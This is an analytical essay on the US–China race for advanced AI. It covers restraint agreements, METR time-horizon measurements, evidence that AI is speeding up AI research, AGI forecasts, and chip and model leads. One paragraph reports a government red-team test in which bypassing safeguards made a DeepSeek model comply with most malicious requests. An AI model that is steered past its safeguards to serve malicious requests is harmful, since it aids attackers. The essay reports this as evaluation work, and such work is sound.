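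Experts disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race might help. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness, but two governments racing for a military advantage have good reasons to keep their progress secret.

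### Agreeing not to seek a decisive win

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state should therefore hold back if it expects the other to do so, and race if it doesn't.

By their numbers, restraint is the better choice for a side that thinks the chance of the other side holding back is above one-ninth, or about 11%. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p.

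This result depends on the low value given to racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 points instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If the lone racer got more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman expect a lone racer to face war, the loss of control over its AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Someone who thinks the winner could avoid these outcomes will see much less reason to cooperate.

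Trust also depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are promising because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing about AI in general in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian systems are often the same, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware.

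Current practice supports Vaynman and Volpe on this point. The companies trying to build the most powerful AI also sell it to the public and to armed forces, and an inspector at a large data centre would have trouble telling whether a training run was for civilian or military use. A secret government project in its own compound would fit Katzke and Futerman's description better.

An agreement could also preserve each side's ability to retaliate without restricting AI research. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. Such an agreement can block a decisive win only while both governments keep it, and the United States later withdrew from the 1972 treaty. Fearon notes that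 the withdrawal appears to have contributed to Russia's work on new weapons such as Poseidon.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. An incident channel might stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side can build.

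Progress has been slow even on the much narrower question of keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions about nuclear weapons. Several governments have endorsed the principle, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that there are no agreed definitions and that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions on how to put it into practice.

Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in his essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies can start using evaluators without China's participation, but this would not stop China from catching up with or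 overtaking them.

Four months earlier, Anthropic had urged the United States to secure its lead over China. The two positions are compatible if a lead makes it safe to slow down. But Qian found that Washington has no clear figure for a sufficient lead, so it may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump in September 2026 as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that has little reason to accept an agreement meant to stop either side from winning.

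### What would show that retaliation was becoming unreliable

A country could hardly hide a large building project, such as covering the oceans with sensors or producing interceptors by the thousand. But Winter-Levy warns in the 80,000 Hours interview that improvements in intelligence analysis could be almost invisible, because the attacker would be using data it already collects. A rival might not know that its launchers had become easy to find.

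Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. For instance, a navy can try to track its own submarines. If it followed the quietest of them for months in the open ocean, while their crews used decoys and tried to escape, that would be a serious warning. Tracking a few noisy submarines through a narrow strait would be much weaker evidence, since the US Navy could do that during the Cold War. A similar test on land would hide real launchers among decoys and cut the searchers off from some of their satellites.

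For cyberattacks, the most worrying discovery would be the same flaw in several supposedly separate parts of a nuclear command network. An AI that can break into hospitals or power companies is dangerous, but that ability is only weak evidence that it could break into nuclear command systems, which governments isolate and protect much more carefully.

A rival that feared its nuclear weapons could be found might also reveal that fear by dispersing its launchers, building more warheads or letting junior commanders launch without orders from the capital. But each of these steps could have another cause, and a government can be wrong about its own weakness. China's recent nuclear build-up, for example, doesn't show that China thinks American AI can find its weapons.

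The most convincing evidence against Fearon's view would be a detection method that kept working after the defender had tried to counter it. If a state spent several years on better decoys, quieter submarines and new communications, and searchers in realistic exercises still found almost everything it tried to hide, Fearon's confidence in countermeasures would be hard to defend.

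## When the required AI capabilities might arrive

Researchers have better evidence about when powerful AI might arrive than about the other conditions for an early decision. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how difficult a task AI models can complete on their own. Its measurements show very fast progress in software work. But most of its tasks have clear answers that a computer can check, which military problems often lack.

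### How METR measures progress

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model then attempted each task about eight times, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. One way to write the curve is:

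P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1 (a round number chosen for illustration), the model succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

An intelligence agency looking for software flaws can run a model a hundred times and keep whatever works, so a 50% success rate may be enough. A commander who lets AI choose targets needs a much higher rate, and METR's headline figures are a poor guide to when AI might reach it.

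### How fast horizons are growing

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the task length at four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The estimated growth rate of AI models' time horizons depends on the start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR's older set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. A correction two months later lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

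The following table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and extends each trend.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | 50% success on a month of work (167 hours) | 50% success on a year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

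The slowest trend reaches a year of work more than two years after the fastest, but all the dates fall by early 2030. If the growth continues, it is therefore reasonable to expect AI that can do very long software projects before 2030.

The recent pace of growth in AI time horizons might not continue. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Its argument is that companies could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while that spending was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

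### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had difficulty setting an upper limit. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with METR's tasks at the time.

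The difference between five and 66 hours is 3.7 doublings, which moves every date by 11 months on the fastest trend in the table and by two years on the slowest.

METR is also unsure how long the longest tasks take people. In January, its collection of 228 tasks included 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. A November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. It found that a systematic error could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its growth rate. A bias that grows with task length could change that rate, for example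 if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

The trend itself has a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

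Much of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls in this easy range, so progress in those years may have been slower than it looks. But the problem doesn't explain the growth since then. GPT-5 reached three hours only eight months after o1 reached 40 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did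 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. It works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as a research direction or a war plan, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and most war plans are never tried.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will transform society. He argues that METR timed too few people and that they were too similar to its own staff. He also quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. The tasks involve no competing agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. His criticism seems too harsh when applied to the software trend, which survived ErnestScribbler's checks. The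 differences he quotes are a much better reason not to treat a 12-hour software horizon as a 12-hour horizon in battle, where there is an enemy, ammunition runs out and some mistakes are fatal.

### Real work at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI describes how its own researchers use AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own. The company estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but poorly at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%).

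Those rates imply a 50% horizon of two or three hours in October, far below the 12 hours METR had measured for an Anthropic model in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He adds that the overestimate is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

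The 50% time horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows slowly. As a rough calculation, if we treat OpenAI's two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates, the 50% horizon grows from about 55 minutes in March to about two hours and 20 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 17. Each curve is based on just two points, both far from the 80% mark, so these estimates are weak, especially for the 80% horizon. But they are consistent with agents attempting longer work with some success while remaining unreliable at short jobs.

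If that is right, uses of AI that can tolerate failure could arrive years before uses that cannot. OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its staff give to agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language article, reports OpenAI's warning that these tasks may have changed as the models improved. If the newer tasks were harder, the success rates understate the improvement.

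### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion would bring all of these dates forward. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI is already accelerating its own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, until 29 October 2026, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews, and published the assessment a week later.

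METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback process behind an intelligence explosion.)

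The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

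These differences greatly affect arrival dates. Suppose a capability was four years away at the old pace. If progress is now 1.1 times as fast and stays that way, the wait falls to 3.6 years. It falls to 2.9 years at 1.4 times the old pace, 2.1 years at 1.9 times, and 1.4 years at 2.9 times.

METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Anthropic's employees believe AI's effect is much larger. In informal polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers those answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

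OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. If a team's progress were proportional to its compute, the first answer would imply that researchers think the agents speed up their work by a factor of about 1.4. The same calculation for staff gives about 1.7. Both figures are probably too high, since a team that loses 30% of its compute can drop its least useful experiments, but they are still far closer to METR's estimate than to 12.

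Other evidence from OpenAI suggests a smaller acceleration. The Russian article reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the same index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which begins in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two periods overlap. Anthropic may have accelerated more than its competitors, but METR suggests other explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

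Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's public statements were more reassuring than its private ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds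 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating, and Anthropic could instead stay at twice its old pace. METR found no obstacle likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the result. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on roughly one year of faster growth at one company, measured on tasks that are easy to check.

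### Forecasts and their definitions

Some forecasts extend these trends, while others rely on the judgement of experts or experienced forecasters. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads. Anthropic put that share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings.

The table also includes forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in spring 2026 surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. OpenAI's date comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

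| Source | What has to arrive | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | AI that outperforms the best programmers | March 2027 | Scenario; the pace could be five times slower or faster |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | December 2027 | The same scenario |
| Todd (November 2026) | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | Plausible if the recent trend continues |
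| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | Company target |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Forecast by about 1,800 people |
| *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* | AGI | About 2029 | Median estimate |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | The first general AI system | October 2032 | Forecast by about 1,900 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
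| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although they were taken at the same time. Only the question with the later date requires robotic skill, enough to assemble a model car from instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher standard in a different way, because its AGI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI fell short in just one of those occupations, that date could be delayed by years without making much difference to a war.

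Forecasts can also change greatly with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, the median forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view, and such medians deserve less trust than their exact years imply.

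The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, assuming that it will exist before 2100. They put the chance of that assumption being true at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

The rest of the spread in forecasts is real disagreement, mostly about how much AI can speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first superhuman programmer, so it makes little difference which of the two a forecaster dates. Someone who doubts that AI can speed up its own development will put decades between them.

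Which row of the table matters depends on how AI would win the competition. The programming forecasts at the top are the closest match for AI that finds and exploits software flaws. Planning a campaign takes judgement, and METR found models weaker at that. Building ocean sensors and interceptors without human workers takes physical skill, which most of these definitions don't require.

### How the forecasts have done so far

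Sceptics have often underestimated how well AI would soon do in tests. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued against Aschenbrenner that language models could not reason. Some of his best evidence came from ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the top model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98%. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

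People close to the work have made the same mistake. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that before METR's team went to Anthropic, it did not expect substantial acceleration.

How accurate *AI 2027* has been depends on the measure. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding shows real progress several months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, the overall pace of progress doubles some time between early 2026 and March 2027, so Anthropic in October 2026 might be a few months ahead or roughly on schedule. Naam finds the scenario far too optimistic about the messy tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents.

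This record is a good reason to expect AI to do well on tests with clear answers sooner than the median expert predicts, but a weaker reason to move forecasts earlier for AI that people can rely on in difficult, unfamiliar work. Aschenbrenner's date of around 2027 has not yet passed, so it is too early to judge.

Kannegieter pointed out that a decade's delay would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments. That policy argument has held up better than his examples.

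### Forecasting the military outcome

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a poor substitute for a forecast of who will win the military competition, or when. If American and Chinese companies built AGI two months apart in 2029, a forecasting question about AGI's arrival would resolve as "yes" that year, even if neither country gained a usable military lead. The question would also leave out the time armies need to field the technology.

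Good forecasting questions need an outcome that a judge can recognise. "Will the United States have a decisive advantage over China by 2031?" is hard to judge, because much of the evidence would be secret and China would have strong reasons to deny it. Narrower questions would work better. If an American company announces an automated AI researcher before 2029, will a Chinese company match it within 12 months? Will either country's navy have an AI system for tracking submarines in regular service by 2031? Forecasters could make each question conditional on the one before and then multiply the probabilities, as described earlier.

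Without a war, it would be almost impossible to judge whether the loser could still retaliate. Forecasters would also have little incentive to predict the most extreme outcome accurately, because a forecasting website would probably not be awarding points after one country had disarmed the other.

### Results that would move the arrival date

An outside assessment that found the same acceleration at a second company would be the strongest reason to expect the capabilities earlier. Anthropic's figure could reflect a peculiarity of its models or its earlier scores, but this would be much less likely if OpenAI's or Google's rate of progress had also doubled.

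Another sign would be AI producing the important research ideas. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. If that became normal, or if METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, the weakness in judgement would be disappearing.

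A steep rise in the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would be more relevant to weapons than another record at 50%. It would also be more relevant if agents began to write dependable code for OpenAI's own systems, which they now fail to do three times out of four.

The required capabilities would seem likely to arrive later if Anthropic's scores returned to their old rate of growth while its compute kept increasing. That would suggest the past year's acceleration was temporary, perhaps because the company had used up the easiest improvements. Slow progress on open-ended tasks would also suggest a later arrival, even if models kept setting records in mathematics and coding. If OpenAI reached March 2028 with agents that still needed people to choose the research and repair the results, forecasts that depend on rapid self-improvement should move later by at least the time the remaining work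 seemed likely to take.

Companies could also choose to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. If companies kept to a slowdown, the capabilities would arrive later, but the delay would not show that the technology was harder to build. It could also end as soon as one company changed its mind.

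## How far ahead the leader is and whether the lead can last

Military competition over AI can be decided early only if one side leads by enough, and the United States and China lead in different things. American companies are months ahead in frontier models and years ahead in AI chips, while some American officials think China is ahead in combat drones. These leads don't combine into one figure, because a better model is of limited use to an air force with few drones to run it on, and a drone factory is worth less if the other side's software can find and jam the drones it builds.

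### The lead in models

Most estimates put the best American models a few months ahead of China's. The Cipher Brief gives a range of three to seven months, but only for the lead over open Chinese models. American experts think China could be about six months behind or less, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, an August 2026 summary of New York Times reporting. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China, says the lead is "at least several months" and calls the estimates uncertain.

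A lag in months is the time between one model reaching a test score and a rival matching it. If an American model first reaches a score in January and a Chinese model matches it in July, the lag on that test is six months. When an American company releases a model that nobody else can match, the length of its lead is unknown until somebody does, so an average of past lags can miss a sudden jump.

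Other comparisons use the difference in scores on a given day. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023. On Arena, people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters may see no difference between two models on a short question even if one is far better at a job that takes all day. The narrower gap is therefore good evidence that Chinese models have caught up at what people ask chatbots, but weak evidence about how well they find flaws in a military network. Converting the gap into months would also require knowing how fast the leader's score is rising.

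Some differences are much larger than either method's estimate. Anthropic reports that when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, used a common technique to bypass safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An army would have reason to worry about a model that outsiders can manipulate so easily, although the test didn't measure ability.

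Much of the evidence about China comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. These may not be China's best models. Anthropic says Chinese companies now seem to keep their strongest models to themselves, and a company may also have a better model that it is still testing. In either case, comparing public models would make the American lead look bigger than it is.

American companies hold models back too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the National Security Agency has been testing Mythos on American military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to the Hindustan Times. A ranking of public models would leave out restricted models like this one, so six months is a reasonable estimate for models that outsiders can test, but the gap between what the two governments can use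 might be larger or smaller.

### Where the chip figures come from

The lead in chips is much bigger, and Anthropic's paper on 2028 relies on it. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire published with the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each chip in the two companies' published plans by the number he thought each company would make.

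The 4% and 2% that Anthropic quoted come from what McGuire calls his aggressive case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

Epoch AI, a research institute, reached a similar answer for 2026 by estimating how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can obtain. Leading AI chips need this memory to feed data to the processor. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In computing power, its output equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty.

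Only 240,000 of those Huawei chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The rest use slower memory, smuggled memory or stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

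SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* sounds much more hopeful for China. It calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity to make them. But those are bare pieces of silicon that can't be used without memory. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate, that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million of them in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of memory. The two views mostly agree once memory is taken into account, so a breakthrough in Chinese memory production would be a more important warning than another chip factory.

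Anthropic also says that with tighter controls the United States would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but it doesn't name the study or say whether the number covers one year's chips or every chip in use. The source appears to be the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, but its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives a range of 21 to 49 times for computing power made in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling. If the United States sold China unlimited numbers of the H200, an improved H100, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The figure of 11 is between these two ranges, and might reflect some chips still reaching China or a count that includes older chips.

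Estimates for whole countries also vary. The table adds three, from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and *Why America Wins* by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025, whatever their power | About 3 times |
| AI Futures Project | Share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 (75% and 15%) | 5 times |
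| RAND | Computing capacity in early 2025 | About 10 times |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 26 times |
| Institute for Progress | Computing power made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |

The smaller numbers mostly cover chips that are already installed, including American chips that China bought or smuggled, while the larger ones cover new production. If both are right, the overall American advantage should grow. Suppose the United States has 50 units of compute and China has 10. If the United States adds 50 in a year and China adds 2, the American advantage grows from fivefold to more than eightfold.

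A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much any one project has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If China still had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, its government could match OpenAI by giving one project nearly every AI chip in the country. Chinese companies would then have almost nothing left to serve their customers, but a government that thought superintelligence would decide everything might accept that.

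### What reaches China anyway

Export controls keep changing. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and a rule in January 2026 let officials approve sales case by case. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, roughly enough to equip one laboratory the size of OpenAI.

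Exporting H200 chips to China can narrow the American lead by adding to China's computing power and reducing that of the United States. Factories that make H200s could instead make newer chips for American customers. The Institute for Progress calculates that, with memory in short supply, the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains from each H200 exported.

Permission to sell H200 chips to China hasn't guaranteed Nvidia deliveries. The company made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and restarted within weeks. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, down from 66% in 2024. China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may be limiting imports as much as Washington is.

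This makes the chip lead less secure than the production figures suggest. McGuire calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. One policy change each in Washington and Beijing could therefore cancel two or three years of the American lead. The Hindustan Times reports that McGuire has called the Trump administration's chip export policy "incoherent".

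Smuggling adds an unknown number of AI chips to China's supply. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy about 83,000 H200s at about $30,000 each, roughly a tenth of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Epoch AI, which has studied the smuggling, says it is uncertain how much goes undetected and how many diverted chips end up in China.

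Chinese companies can also rent American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%.

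Anthropic said in May 2026 that American law did not cover this kind of remote access, whereas American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says the controls have expanded to cover it. Either way, rented compute is a poor basis for a military programme because the owner can switch it off in a crisis, which is not possible with chips already in China.

### Drones and factories

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces showed several models of drone that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told the New York Times that the parade led Pentagon officials to conclude that America's combat drone programme was behind. The Indian Express republished the story as *Mutually automated destruction*.

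The officials pushed American companies to hurry. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, the defence company Anduril began making drones at a factory in Ohio. The drones looked similar to the Chinese ones, and a defence official called their production part of an effort to close the gap.

A parade can show that a country has built several aircraft, but not whether they work against jamming or how many its factories can make in a month. Officials who want more money for drones also have a reason to talk up China's, although these officials presumably had secret intelligence as well as the parade. The Indian Express says it is unclear which country leads overall, since many programmes are still in development and budgets are classified. The Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and some researchers think China spends a comparable amount.

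Even so, the concern fits the two countries' industrial strengths. China makes far more small drones than the United States, and American manufacturers still get parts from there. The United States is therefore poorly placed to win early by any route that depends on millions of drones, and a six-month lead in models would do little to change that unless the models could be used to build factories.

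### How a lead gets shorter

Distillation is the most disputed way of catching up, because a developer needs only a rival model's answers, not its code or weights. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories collect such answers from American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Elbaum illustrates how cheap distillation can be with a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers produced a model that followed instructions well for $600, compared with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started from Llama, so Meta had already paid for most of the work. Distillation improves a model that somebody has already trained, and Anthropic accepts that a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively.

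It is unclear how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who calls it a shortcut and an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that calls it a "back door". In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding lists this dependence among the paper's unfounded assumptions. He argues that Anthropic defines an attack too broadly and that, having paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, it is in a poor position to accuse others. Both points may be fair, but neither is evidence about how Chinese models got so good.

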